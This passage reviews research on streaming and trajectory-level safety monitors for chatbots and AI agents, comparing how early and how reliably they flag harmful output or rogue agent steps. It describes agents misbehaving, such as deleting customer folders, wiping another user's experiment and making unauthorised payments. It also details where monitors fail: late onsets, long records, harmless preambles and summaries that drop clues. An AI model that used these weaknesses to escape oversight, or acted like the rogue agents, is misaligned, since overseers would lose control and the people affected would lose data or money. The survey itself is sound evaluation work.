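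Qwen3Guard-Stream scores about two points of F1 lower than the version that reads complete responses, because it reads only the text so far. However, it processes each token once, whereas the other version would have to reread the growing text at every check.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that waits for a chunk of text so that it has more context, judges everything written so far, and shows the user the chunk only if it passes. The chatbot writes the next chunk during the check. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, less than a chatbot needs to write ten tokens at ordinary speeds, so the total delay is also about 36 milliseconds. If the chatbot paused for each of 16 checks, the delay would be 576 milliseconds.

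SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two "sentences", on average over five benchmarks, and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. The software also splits text at commas, so a "sentence" has about ten tokens and two cover roughly the first 20. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 70% of the same unsafe responses within two "sentences" and wrongly flagged 9.3% of safe ones. One of the benchmarks is Yu and colleagues' own dataset, built in the same way as SentGuard's training data. Without it, SentGuard flagged 91% of unsafe responses and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 78%.

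If a monitor checks text that is already on the screen, the user sees everything up to the alarm. SentGuard holds back each chunk until it has checked it, so the user never sees the chunk that triggers the alarm, but the system can't take back earlier chunks that it wrongly passed.

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid labelling tokens. They start from an existing filter for complete responses and use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into separate features, few of which are active at once. They select the features that differ most between safe and unsafe examples (typically 32) and add up their activations at each token, giving more weight to the features that separate the two groups best. The monitor stops the response as soon as one token's total passes a threshold.

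### Alarms that come before the harm

Fang and colleagues also tested whether streaming monitors stop at the right place. Human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. The streaming content monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream both tended to raise the alarm well before that token. The distribution of NExT-Guard's alarms was closer to that of the human marks.

This seems to conflict with the 86% in the Qwen team's test. Part of the difference may come from how the two tests define a correct location. An alarm on the first word of an unsafe sentence counts as exact when annotators mark sentences but early when they mark tokens. The samples also differ, and Fang and colleagues chose responses whose unsafe parts were easy to locate. Their comparison shows where alarms and onsets fall over all 300 responses, so we can't tell from it how early the alarm came in any one of them.

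If a response does turn harmful, an alarm that comes too soon still protects the user. But the monitor may be reacting to the topic, and the same words could appear in a safe answer. Fang and colleagues give examples in which Qwen3Guard-Stream seems to react to single words in this way. Such alarms may also explain some of the earliness behind the 18% figure, because Li and colleagues measured where the alarm came in the response, not how far it was from where the harm began.

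Fang and colleagues' other tests suggest that FineHarm is unusually favourable to the streaming content monitor. The monitor's F1 for harmful responses was 97 on FineHarm but averaged only 74.5 on three other datasets. The other streaming monitors they compared scored between 73 and 77 on those three datasets, and NExT-Guard scored 84. Part of the drop occurs because the datasets define harm differently. The rest is probably because the monitor was trained on data similar to FineHarm's test data.

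### How much the later text changes

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (October 2026), Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues directly measured how much a classifier gains from reading more of a response. They collected 41,944 responses from seven open models to about 6,000 prompts. Only 3.7% were harmful, which is far closer to real traffic than FineHarm's 44%. They trained five classifiers on complete responses and tested them on the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of each response, up to the full text.

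The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.04 on this test set. After 30% of the text, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their final scores. For four of the five classifiers, most of the gain came within the first 10% of the text.

The best classifier was a version of Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta. It scored 0.05 with only the prompt, 0.78 after 30% of the response and 0.885 after all of it. Reading the last 70% therefore improved the ranking by about 0.1, a modest but real gain. The score is an average over all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how many individual verdicts changed or how many responses first became harmful after the 30% mark.

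The study therefore doesn't show that a monitor could safely stop after reading 30% of a response. Mishra and colleagues did not run a monitor that decides whether to stop or continue, and they note that they can't report how many harmful responses such a monitor would let through. They also warn that an attacker could open with a harmless preamble or delay the harmful part until after a check. A monitor would need the response's total length to stop at 30%, and that isn't available while the chatbot is still writing.

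### Stopping because the text looks safe

None of these studies tests early clearance. The monitors described so far keep checking until they raise an alarm or the response ends. *FreoStream* (2026) likewise defines the monitor's task as blocking the response at the first unsafe token and otherwise letting it continue. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) comes closer in principle, because its monitor forecasts whether a response will turn harmful instead of detecting that it already has. Early clearance would need a reliable forecast of safety, but the paper uses its forecasts to intervene sooner.

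The published detection times can be used to estimate the effect of a depth limit. Yu and colleagues report the share of unsafe responses that each monitor flagged within its first one, two, four and six chunks. A monitor that stopped reading at one of those points would miss the remaining unsafe responses. The table shows the shares averaged across the five benchmarks.

| Monitor stops reading after | SentGuard would miss | Qwen3Guard-Stream would miss |
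| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 chunk (about 10 tokens) | 20% | 45% |
| 2 chunks | 9% | 30% |
| 4 chunks | 5% | 17% |
| 6 chunks (about 60 tokens) | 3% | 12% |

SentGuard's figures for stopping after six chunks look good on average but vary widely between benchmarks. On WildGuardTest, which has the longest unsafe responses of the five benchmarks, Qwen3Guard-Stream would still miss 33% after six chunks. Based on the timing of its alarms, the streaming content monitor would miss about half of FineHarm's harmful responses if it stopped after 10% of the text and up to a fifth if it stopped after 30%, compared with about 3% when it reads to the end.

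A clearance rule based on scores could do better than these limits, because the monitor could keep reading doubtful responses and clear only those that look safest. Researchers could test this on existing data by running a monitor over complete responses, clearing each response after its scores stay low for a set number of tokens, and counting how many harmful responses it cleared.

In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared their streaming monitor, also called Kelp, with SafeDecoding, a method that changes how a chatbot chooses its words. They observed that SafeDecoding affects only the first one or two tokens. Kelp checks every token and replaces flagged responses with a refusal. Without any defence, 16.5% of responses were harmful. SafeDecoding reduced this to 14.4%, and Kelp reduced it to 2.0%. The comparison can't isolate the effect of stopping early, because the methods also work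 differently, with SafeDecoding steering the text and Kelp judging it.

### Harmful prompts and early onset

When a prompt asks for something harmful, the first few words of the response often show whether the model has agreed, so detection after 20 tokens is less remarkable than it sounds. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. One model begins by saying that it can't help, and the other begins with "Sure!" and lists steps.

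The prompt alone is not enough to predict whether a response will be harmful. In Mishra and colleagues' data, at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe, and all seven models responded harmfully to only 18 prompts. But a harmful prompt followed by a cooperative opening is strong evidence of a harmful response, and most of the test data consist of such cases or of refusals.

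FineHarm is an extreme example. Harmful prompts produced 12,677 of its 12,837 harmful responses (98.8%), and the monitor reads the prompt as well as the response. A rule that recognised every harmful prompt and flagged the response without reading it would miss 1.2% of FineHarm's harmful responses and flag 37.5% of its safe ones. The model trained on complete responses, in the middle row of the first table, had very similar results: it missed 1.6% and flagged 36.8%, so it may have been judging little more than the prompt. The streaming content monitor clearly learned more, since it flagged only 2.3% of the safe responses, but telling agreement from refusal would account for much of the improvement.

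The other 160 harmful responses followed harmless prompts and are FineHarm's closest match to misbehaviour without warning. The test set is a tenth of the data, so it should contain about 16 of them. Missing all 16 would lower the monitor's recall by only about 1.2 percentage points, so a high overall score is almost no evidence of how well the monitor handles such cases.

Harm also begins early in most of FineHarm's harmful responses. Li and colleagues found that harmful words are spread roughly evenly over the responses, and took this as evidence that a monitor can't succeed by memorising positions. The even spread also suggests that harm doesn't usually begin late and then continue, since that would concentrate harmful words towards the end. An average harmful response has 21 sentences, of which 46% are harmful. If these were scattered at random, harm would typically begin in the second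 or third sentence, about a tenth of the way through. That matches the finding that the monitor catches half of the harmful responses within their first 10%.

Some responses do turn harmful later. One FineHarm prompt asks for some numbers to be sorted, a poem about the ocean, instructions for hacking someone's email, and a breakfast recipe. The response sorts the numbers and finishes the poem before it reaches the hacking instructions. Even here, a monitor that reads the prompt can see the harmful request before the response begins. It would have no such warning with an agent that might do something harmful after its password is rejected halfway through an ordinary task.

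Response length also affects the percentages. Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard read 27% of an unsafe response on BeaverTails before the alarm, but only 5% on WildGuardTest. The number of tokens it saved implies that responses averaged about 87 tokens on BeaverTails and 473 on WildGuardTest, so the alarm came after roughly 22 or 23 tokens on both. On the other three benchmarks, it came after 16 to 21. If the harm in a long response began in the middle, reading the first 5% would reveal nothing about it.

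If a 400-word response turns harmful at word 300, a monitor that recognises the harm immediately can protect the user by stopping the text before most of the harmful part appears. But it will already have read three-quarters of the response. If all harmful responses were like this and made up 1% of the total, catching 97% of them would save only 0.24% of the reading.

The test sets that include written reasoning give some evidence that detection is slower when unsafe content starts later. On Yu and colleagues' own dataset, where the text begins with the model's reasoning and risks can build gradually, SentGuard flagged 55% of unsafe responses in the first chunk, compared with 76% to 96% on the other four datasets. It had caught nearly all of them by the sixth chunk, so the delay was short. Conversations with several turns seem harder, judging by the red-teaming results in the calibrated-threshold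 experiments.

Early cues may also differ from one chatbot to another. Li, Wu and colleagues criticise FineHarm and similar datasets because the responses don't come from the model the monitor is supposed to protect. They trained versions of Kelp on one model's responses and tested them on another's. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, training on a larger Qwen model's responses worked almost as well as training on Qwen3-8B's own. Training on responses from Meta's Llama worked noticeably worse, especially when a single flagged token was enough to stop the text. The researchers suspect this is partly because the models refuse requests differently. If so, a monitor may no longer detect harmful responses from their opening words after the deployer switches to a new chatbot.

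## Experiments on how soon monitors catch misbehaving agents

To measure how quickly a monitor reacts to a misbehaving agent, researchers need runs in which they know where the misbehaviour begins. Real logs seldom mark that point, so Felicia and colleagues had a language model write synthetic runs for StepShield, whose latest version contains 9,429. No agent carried out any of them. Each prompt gave the model a coding task and a number of steps, and prompts for "rogue" runs also gave a type of violation and the step at which to begin it. The violations follow 127 patterns taken from security databases, published reports and incidents the researchers had seen at work.

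Each rogue run is paired with a clean run of the same task. A second model checked the step at which each rogue run turns rogue, and four of the researchers reviewed every disputed run and a fifth of the others. In the test, a detector is given each action before it would be carried out, along with only the earlier steps, and only its first alarm counts.

### Three measures of timing

The early intervention rate is the share of a detector's alarms on rogue runs that come at the onset or within the next three steps. The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the onset to the alarm, and it is negative if alarms tend to come before the onset. Tokens saved is the share of the text from the onset to the end of the run that the alarm prevents, excluding alarms that come before the onset.

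Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete old logs from a server. The run has ten steps of equal length. The agent looks through the logs in the first four steps, deletes one folder of customer files in each of steps 5 to 9, and reports back at step 10. In a clean version of the run, it deletes only logs. Two detectors flag the first run and pass the clean one, so both are 100% accurate.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
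| --- | --- | --- |
| First alarm | Step 5 | Step 9 |
| Counts as early intervention | Yes | No |
| Intervention gap | 0 steps | 4 steps |
| Tokens saved | 100% | 33% |
| Customer folders lost | None | Four |

Under these measures, an alarm can still count as early when it comes after the harm. In the online-shop example, the onset is at step 8 and the agent changes the customer database at step 9, yet an alarm at step 10 would count as early intervention. A three-step grace period is too long for irreversible actions.

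### Results for four detectors

Felicia and colleagues tested four detectors on 216 runs, half of them rogue. The runs were based on incident templates that the team had not used to develop the detectors. StaticGuard searches each step for 847 text patterns, and ConstraintGuard checks 23 categories of rules, such as a ban on writing files outside a permitted folder. LLMJudge uses GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge each step with up to five earlier steps as context. HybridGuard runs StaticGuard first and sends only the uncertain steps to LLMJudge.

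| Detector | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap | Tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StaticGuard | 86% | 78% | 23% | −5.0 steps | 79% |
| ConstraintGuard | 24% | 25% | 8% | −5.3 steps | Too few alarms |
| LLMJudge | 95% | 6% | 89% | −0.4 steps | 91% |
| HybridGuard | 76% | 44% | 40% | −2.7 steps | 88% |

The early intervention rate leaves out the runs that a detector missed. When those are included, LLMJudge caught 85% of all rogue runs in time and StaticGuard caught 20%. StaticGuard's timing was no better than chance, since an alarm at a random step would have an early intervention rate of 24%. Its score of 79% for tokens saved seems good only because that measure does not account for its many premature alarms.

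HybridGuard shows a risk of putting a cheap filter in front of a better monitor. StaticGuard decided 74% of the steps without calling the language model, which cut the cost of those calls by the same share. But the language model didn't check StaticGuard's alarms or the steps it passed, so HybridGuard inherited many of StaticGuard's mistakes. It missed 24% of rogue runs, compared with 5% for LLMJudge. If the filter could only pass steps or send them to the language model, it would cause fewer false alarms, but the language model would still not read any unsafe step that the filter passed.

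Felicia and colleagues argue that accuracy hides differences in timing. The folder example shows that it can, but their own results illustrate this poorly. LLMJudge was 95% accurate and StaticGuard 54%, so accuracy alone is enough to choose between them.

Even LLMJudge's false alarm rate would be a problem in practice. The researchers calculate that 60% of its alarms would be correct if 8.1% of runs were rogue, the share in their large test set. If one run in 1,000 were rogue, only about one alarm in 60 would be correct. OpenAI's o4-mini, used as the judge instead, flagged just 0.9% of clean runs but missed 12% of rogue ones.

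The figures depend heavily on which runs are in the test. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, LLMJudge flagged 36% of the clean runs and StaticGuard only 19%, which reverses their order. The researchers attribute this to the clean runs in this set, which came from the templates they had used to develop the detection patterns. LLMJudge's early intervention rate on this set was 68% when the onset fell in the first quarter of the run and 49% when it fell in the last. Almost any alarm after such a late onset comes within three steps, so slow alarms can't explain the drop. LLMJudge must have raised more alarms too soon or missed more runs.

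### Alarms before the onset

The first version of the StepShield paper counted any alarm at or before the onset of rogue behavior as early intervention, so a detector that flagged the first step of every run would have scored 100%. Under the current definition, that detector would score zero because no run in the dataset goes rogue at step 1.

The current definition may be too strict in some cases, because a monitor could have noticed a real warning sign before onset. Clean runs help distinguish a forecast from a lucky false alarm. Suppose a monitor flags 30 of 100 rogue runs before onset, and the researcher counts how many of their 100 clean partners it flags before the same step. If it flags 28, nearly all of its early alarms are of a kind it also raises on harmless work. If it flags three, most of its early alarms are responses to something more common in runs about to go wrong.

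The published figures allow a rough version of this check. About 7 of LLMJudge's 103 alarms on rogue runs came before the misbehaviour began, and it flagged 6 of the 108 clean runs at some point. These rates are similar, so the early alarms are little evidence that LLMJudge can forecast misbehaviour. StaticGuard flagged 84 of the 108 clean runs, so we would expect it to raise early alarms on rogue runs even if it had no ability to forecast.

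Even a large difference between rogue and clean runs would not prove that a monitor can forecast what a real agent will do. The model that wrote the rogue runs was writing toward a rogue outcome from the first step, and the openings of those runs are not identical to those of their clean partners. The early steps may therefore contain hints that a real agent would not leave.

### Runs with identical beginnings

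*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoided this problem by giving both runs the same beginning. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 first completed 80 ordinary tasks, which involved operating a desktop computer, answering questions about company accounts or querying hospital records. The researchers then made 81 altered runs. Each repeats a clean run up to a chosen step, where an added instruction makes the agent depart from its task, for example by pursuing a side goal. The researchers staged the departure, but the agent did carry out the steps. The study tests whether the agent is still doing what the user delegated, so not every departure is dangerous.

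Their monitor starts by having a language model list what the agent must do to complete the task. At each step, the model fills in a form about the latest action, including whether it fits the agent's role, serves the user's goal and rests on evidence that the agent has seen. A fixed formula turns the answers into a deviation score uₜ, which is 0 when nothing is wrong. The monitor then updates a running total,

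sₜ = 0.85sₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

and raises an alarm when the total crosses 0.65. A few extra rules can raise an alarm sooner.

As with CUSUM, a long clean beginning does not offset later deviations in this total. But CUSUM subtracts an amount for each clean step, while this total only decays. If every step of a safe run had a slight deviation of 0.12, the total would cross the threshold at step 11. He and colleagues acknowledge that longer harmless runs can trigger alarms this way. Their runs averaged only 7.9 steps, so a low false alarm rate on them may not carry over to runs of several hundred steps.

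The next table shows the results when Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, filled in the form.

| Task | Altered runs | Alarm before onset | Alarm at onset | Alarm after onset | Missed | Clean runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop computer | 24 | 1 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 of 24 |
| Company accounts | 27 | 2 | 19 | 4 | 2 | 1 of 26 |
| Hospital records | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |

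The monitor caught 78 of the 81 departures, usually at the onset or about one step later. With GPT-4o filling in the form, it also caught 78 and flagged no clean runs. A one-step difference means little because the onset is uncertain. When another model labelled the onset in a sample of the runs, it chose the same step 63% of the time and came within one step 84% of the time.

The three alarms before the onset can't be forecasts, because the altered run is the same as the clean one up to that point. They are about as common as the false alarms on clean runs. The identical beginnings also mean that the study can't test whether a monitor could forecast misbehaviour if a real agent gave early signs of it.

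He and colleagues also claim that single steps don't contain enough information to detect a departure. On a separate set of 216 short runs, they scored each step with nine measures. The best measure ranked a step from an altered run above a step from a clean run about 73% of the time. But they labelled every step of an altered run as positive, including the steps before the onset, which match the clean run. If half of the steps in altered runs come before the onset, even a perfect measure would score only 75%. So the 73% is a poor indication of how well a monitor could judge the steps that are part of the departure.

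AgentAuditor, which reads the complete record and judges its general safety, had an average F1 of 30 on the altered runs, while the new monitor scored 86 without seeing later steps. MAS-Shield scored 66 but flagged 97% of the clean runs. AgentAuditor and MAS-Shield were built for other purposes, so the scores are not a fair ranking, but they do show that reading a run to the end helps little if the monitor checks for the wrong problem.

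The new monitor has a similar weakness. In another 87 runs, the agent seems to make progress but leaves part of the task undone, relies on weak evidence or keeps working after it has finished. With Qwen3.5-9B, the monitor flagged 19 of the 31 desktop runs but only 8 of the other 56. On a desktop, a changed setting shows that the task is complete, whereas an agent that rereads company accounts may be checking its answer. The monitor also used about 32,000 to 37,000 tokens per run, which is a lot for runs of around eight steps.

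### Predicting how a run will end

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to forecast, after each step, how likely the complete run is to be unsafe. A language model reads the run, and a small network tracks how that model's internal activations change from one action to the next. The training data label only whole runs, so they don't show when a run becomes unsafe. Training lowers the estimate at every step of a safe run and raises it in an unsafe run, more strongly towards the end because the early steps may contain no evidence of risk.

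The runs come from two existing benchmarks, which the researchers describe as synthetic. ATBench has 1,000 runs with about nine turns each, and roughly half are unsafe. ASSEBench runs average five to six turns.

The main measure of timing is the early detection rate, the share of unsafe runs flagged before the final step. A monitor can score well on it by flagging nearly everything. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, reached 54% on ATBench when asked to judge the runs directly, compared with 41% for the main version of TRACES. But Qwen3-4B's scores separated safe from unsafe runs no better than guessing.

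Li and colleagues also report the share of early alarms that were correct. Since the test set has about 99 unsafe and 101 safe runs, we can use that share to calculate how many safe runs each version of the monitor flagged early.

| Version of the monitor | Unsafe runs flagged before the final step | Safe runs flagged before the final step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores each step separately | 23% | 1% |
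| Tracks the run, without explicit changes between steps | 35% | 6% |
| Full TRACES | 41% | 13% |
| Trained to treat every step of an unsafe run as unsafe | 87% | 65% |

The last version detects more than twice as many unsafe runs early as the full monitor, but it also flags five times as many safe ones. The gap between the two columns is smaller for this version than for the full monitor. On ASSEBench, the full monitor's early detection rate ranged from 32% to 62% across parts of the benchmark.

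The safe runs that the monitor flagged show what raises its risk estimate. In one, an agent checks an invoice, confirms that the payee is active and verified, and then sends a payment reminder. The estimate jumps when the agent looks up the payee, although this check is part of doing the job carefully. In another, an agent tests a database with made-up customer data, and the estimate is high from the first step, perhaps because of an access key. The estimate falls later, but by then the monitor has already raised the alarm.

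In one unsafe run, an agent reads an identifier from a picture in a maintenance video and, without checking the identifier, uses it to change the settings of a heating and cooling system. The monitor's risk estimate stays low until the agent makes the change in the fourth and final step. A monitor that cleared this run after three steps would have missed the only action that raised the estimate.

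In one unsafe run, the monitor raises an alarm when the agent records personal details in a customer database, four steps before the agent starts a purchase that nobody has confirmed. The alarm is a forecast only if the unsafe behavior begins with the purchase rather than with the recording of personal details. The benchmark doesn't label where unsafe behavior begins, so cases like this make it hard to say how many of the early alarms were true forecasts.

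### What a monitor would miss by stopping early

None of the three studies tests a depth limit or early clearance, but their data allow some estimates. In the instructions for writing StepShield runs, the length is drawn uniformly from 3 to 20 steps, and the onset is then drawn uniformly from step 2 to the second-to-last step. The next table shows how many rogue runs would have their onset after a given depth limit.

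| Monitor stops after | Rogue runs with a later onset |
| --- | --- |
| 3 steps | 67% |
| 5 steps | 46% |
| 10 steps | 17% |
| 15 steps | 3% |
| 20 steps | 0% |

Agents in the 216 test runs may turn rogue later than this. In those runs, an alarm at a random step came an average of three steps before the agent turned rogue. If the onsets were evenly spread, the average gap would be about zero.

A 20-step limit does no harm in this dataset because no run is longer than 20 steps. If runs had 200 steps and misbehavior onsets were spread just as evenly, the limit would miss 90% of the onsets. The researchers chose the even spread, so the dataset can't be used to determine whether real agents might misbehave mostly near the start of a run or mostly near the end.

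He and colleagues labelled an onset in each altered run but don't report how the onsets are distributed, so the same calculation isn't possible. Because the clean and altered runs begin identically, a rule that clears a clean run after step 5 must also clear any altered version that departs from the task after that step.

Forecasts could improve on this only if unsafe runs look different early on, and the TRACES results suggest that they sometimes do. At four points between 20% and 80% of the way through ATBench runs, the monitor gave an unsafe run a higher score than a safe one 78% of the time on average. If safe and unsafe runs' scores were each normally distributed with equal spread, a rule with that accuracy would clear about 14% of unsafe runs when set to clear half of the safe ones.

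In this study, the monitor identified 91 of the 99 unsafe runs after reading them in full, but it had flagged only 41 before the last step. Stopping one step early would have left 58 unsafe runs without an alarm. Some of these may have become unsafe only at the end. In others, the risk may have been visible earlier, but the monitor's estimate may have risen late because its training put more weight on the later steps of unsafe runs.

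## Experiments on trajectory length and the position of misbehaviour

A monitor that reads every step can still misjudge what it reads, and may do so more often as the record grows. If a long record confuses the monitor badly enough, it would catch more unsafe steps by reading only a sample of the run in short passages. But more text can also help, as it did in HINTBench, where models judged complete runs better than prefixes. Most experiments on longer records test whether a judge can find an agent's mistakes, which only partly overlaps with finding misconduct.

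### Finding mistakes in long runs

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by tool-using agents as correct, neutral or incorrect. They then had 20 language models label the same steps after reading each complete run. The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps (step accuracy). In 65.8% of runs, it picked the same first incorrect step as the people did, or agreed that there was none (first-error accuracy).

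On the longest quarter of the runs in each dataset, the models' step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower and their first-error accuracy 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Some of this drop probably comes from the models' tendency to call steps correct rather than from difficulty in reading long runs. That tendency earns them full marks on an error-free run and none on a run with an error, and the longest quarter should contain more runs with errors because failed runs are longer than successful ones in three of the four datasets. The runs in these datasets are also short by current standards, averaging 3 to 16 agent steps depending on the dataset and the outcome.

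*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested longer trajectories, including programming runs that average 120 steps. The judges were told that a run had failed and had to identify the critical error, the earliest step at which a correct action could have turned the failure into a success. Existing methods identified this step correctly in 35–50% of short runs but less than 15% of long ones. The new method, TrajDebug, stayed above 20% on long runs.

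A judge that picked a step at random would be right 5% of the time in a 20-step run and less than 1% of the time in a 120-step run, so some decline in accuracy is expected simply because longer runs have more steps to choose from. Long runs also contain more errors that a judge could mistake for the critical one. Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, and the agents later repaired 62% of those that weren't critical. Human annotators also agreed less on the long programming runs than on customer-service runs of about 29 steps (kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.67 against 0.91).

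*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that six large models also struggled to locate the first mistake in a run. The best located it in 27% of software-engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. A far smaller model trained on labelled runs did better than all six, so the poor results partly reflect a lack of training for the task.

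None of these figures can be converted into a missed-detection rate. A monitor that flags a run because of its third unsafe step has still caught the run, even though it would score zero for locating the first.

### Mistakes and misconduct

In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, an agent runs out of disk space while building a project and clears the largest directory it can find, which holds the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finishes the build, and the run counts as solved.

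By the study's definition, a step is a mistake only if it leads the task away from every path that could still solve it. Deleting someone else's experiment doesn't stop the build, so it need not count as a mistake, and a judge could ignore it and still get a perfect score. Many steps that do count as mistakes harm nobody. In two of Fan and colleagues' datasets, a large share of first errors occur at the first step, often because the agent formatted a tool call wrongly.

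*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested the effect of length on a task closer to misconduct. The monitor had to decide whether an assistant's answer had leaked another customer's private data. It received two runs of the same session, with the other customer's data changed in the second, and an instruction to block the answer if it differed between them. The answer appeared halfway through the session, and sessions ranged from 2 to 64 turns.

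Two of the seven monitors lost up to 39 points of accuracy between the shortest and the longest sessions, falling from nearly perfect to barely better than chance. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average over all seven declined smoothly, although no individual monitor followed that pattern, and results on short sessions did not predict which monitors would fail. A deployer would therefore have to test its own monitor at the session lengths it will handle in use.

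Xu's task is simple once the monitor has found the two answers. In *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), the monitor has to notice a violation in a single record. The agent's job is to read a user's emails, work out what she owes her friends and pay them. In the unsafe runs it breaks a rule, for example by paying the wrong person or spending from a forbidden budget. The researchers created runs in six length ranges, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000, mostly by adding unrelated email and file searches. Each unsafe run has a safe partner that differs only in the violation.

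The monitors were seven Claude models, from version 3.5 to 4.5, which read the whole run and rated its suspiciousness from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues measured the suspicion gap, the average score of the unsafe runs minus that of the safe ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to almost nothing above 50,000 tokens. If safe and unsafe runs get the same scores, no alarm threshold can separate them. The paper also reports that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated safe runs as more suspicious than unsafe ones. Long records therefore both hid the violation and made the monitors more suspicious of harmless material.

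Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, likewise found that longer review windows raised correct rejections and false rejections together.

One of Yang and colleagues' four types of violation shows only when the monitor considers several payments together. For this type, filler made up just 6% of the text in the longest runs, a smaller share than in the shortest. The longest runs therefore can't be short runs with filler added, and may differ from them in ways other than length. For the other three types, filler made up more than half of the text in the longest runs, so length is a more likely cause.

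### Whether monitors overlook the middle

Language models often use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at either end. A monitor with this weakness would be more likely to miss violations there, even if it read everything. To test for this, Yang and colleagues placed violations at the beginning, middle and end of the runs, with 20 runs for each combination of length and position.

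However, the study reports its results by length and type of violation, not by position, so it doesn't show whether violations in the middle were harder to catch. Figures for single combinations would also be imprecise. If a monitor caught 10 of 20 violations, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

In Xu's test, the answer was always in the middle, and five of the seven monitors could still use it after 64 turns. This is a little evidence against a general blind spot for the middle of a long record, but the target was specified exactly. In StepShield, the judge intervened in time less often when misbehaviour began late, but it saw at most five earlier steps, so that result doesn't show how well a monitor reads a long record either.

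### Three ways to read a long record

In the simplest method, the monitor reads the whole record once and then gives a verdict. For a run of 200 steps with 500 tokens each, it reads 100,000 tokens. Its accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares two prompts for the same 14-billion-parameter model. When asked to judge the outcome, the model flagged 45% of "silent" faults, which leave the agent's final reply unchanged, but also 33% of clean runs. When told to check every step, it detected about 86% of all faults. Among the five types of fault that consist of an action the agent took, it detected 209 cases and named the right step in all of them.

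A monitor can also read in fixed blocks and keep a running summary. It might read steps 1 to 20, write a summary of 1,000 tokens, then read that summary with steps 21 to 40 and update it, continuing this way to the end. Over 200 steps this takes 109,000 tokens, 9% more than a single pass, but the monitor never reads more than 11,000 at once. It can also raise an alarm after any block, while the agent is still working. The weakness is that the monitor must choose what to keep in the summary before reading the later steps, so it may drop details that turn out to matter.

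The third method is to gather evidence from across the record before reaching a verdict. Yang and colleagues tested a two-stage version in which one model reads the complete run and fills in a short form, called a ledger, with the facts relevant to one type of violation. Another model sees only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. On runs longer than 50,000 tokens, this kept the suspicion gap for Sonnet 4.5 above 1.5 points for most types of violation, while the single pass left almost no gap.

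The comparison favours the ledger, because each form is designed for the violation that the run might contain, while the single-pass monitor had only a general instruction to look for concerning behaviour. For three of the four types, the form has a space for "pass" or "fail", so the first model has already judged whether the agent broke the rule. The improvement may come from the specific question as much as from the two stages. A deployer who doesn't know what to expect would need a separate ledger for each type, which would mean reading those 100,000 tokens four times. A violation that no form covers might never reach the second model.

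TrajDebug gathers evidence one step at a time, using a model that sees the task instructions and the current step in detail, a shorter version of the previous two steps, and brief notes on everything earlier. The model may report an error only if it can quote both what the agent did or claimed and the instruction, result or earlier statement that this contradicts. Later stages check whether the agent repaired the error and whether it had lasting effects. Removing both the quotation rule and TrajDebug's error categories lowered average accuracy on the two new datasets from 39% to 34%. But the agent had failed its task in every test run, so the results don't measure how often TrajDebug would report an error when the agent had done nothing wrong.

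*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines compression with a full reading. (TRACE is a different system from TRACES, the forecasting monitor in the previous section.) One model reads the complete record and compresses it into 16 vectors, which are trained to carry signs of risk. A second model then reads the complete record with those vectors attached to direct its attention.

Hong and colleagues compared this with MAGE, which keeps a fixed-size running memory, and with an ordinary model fine-tuned to classify the record in one pass. ASSEBench consists of short agent runs, and its figures here are for monitors built on Qwen3-8B. LongSafety tests longer texts and uses its own measure of safety rate.

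| Reading method | Accuracy on ASSEBench | Safety rate on LongSafety, above 8,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pass, fine-tuned model | 80% | Below 50% |
| Running memory (MAGE) | 83% | 55% |
| Compressed guide and full text (TRACE) | 92% | 76% |

On the shortest LongSafety texts, MAGE and TRACE scored about 78% and 79%. As the texts grew, MAGE lost 23 points and TRACE lost three, which supports the idea that a running memory loses early evidence. However, TRACE also led by more than eight points on ASSEBench's short runs, so its advantage can't come only from handling length better.

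MAGE can warn while the agent is working, but TRACE needs the complete record, so it can't prevent harm during the run. TRACE makes long reviews more accurate, but it doesn't reduce the computation they need because it reads everything twice.

### What a summary can lose

If a running summary has a 95% chance of keeping a weak clue each time the monitor rewrites it, a clue from the first of ten blocks has a 63% chance of surviving all nine rewrites. A summary would tend to drop a clue like the access token fragment in OpenAI's example, because the fragment looks like meaningless text until the agent joins it to the other half.

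A summary may also keep a conclusion and lose the evidence for it. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) raises this problem for agents' own memory. It stores the original actions and observations separately and links each conclusion to them, so that the agent can look them up when something no longer fits. The same design would suit a monitor. If the summary includes "the user approved the transfer", the monitor could open the step where the approval supposedly happened.

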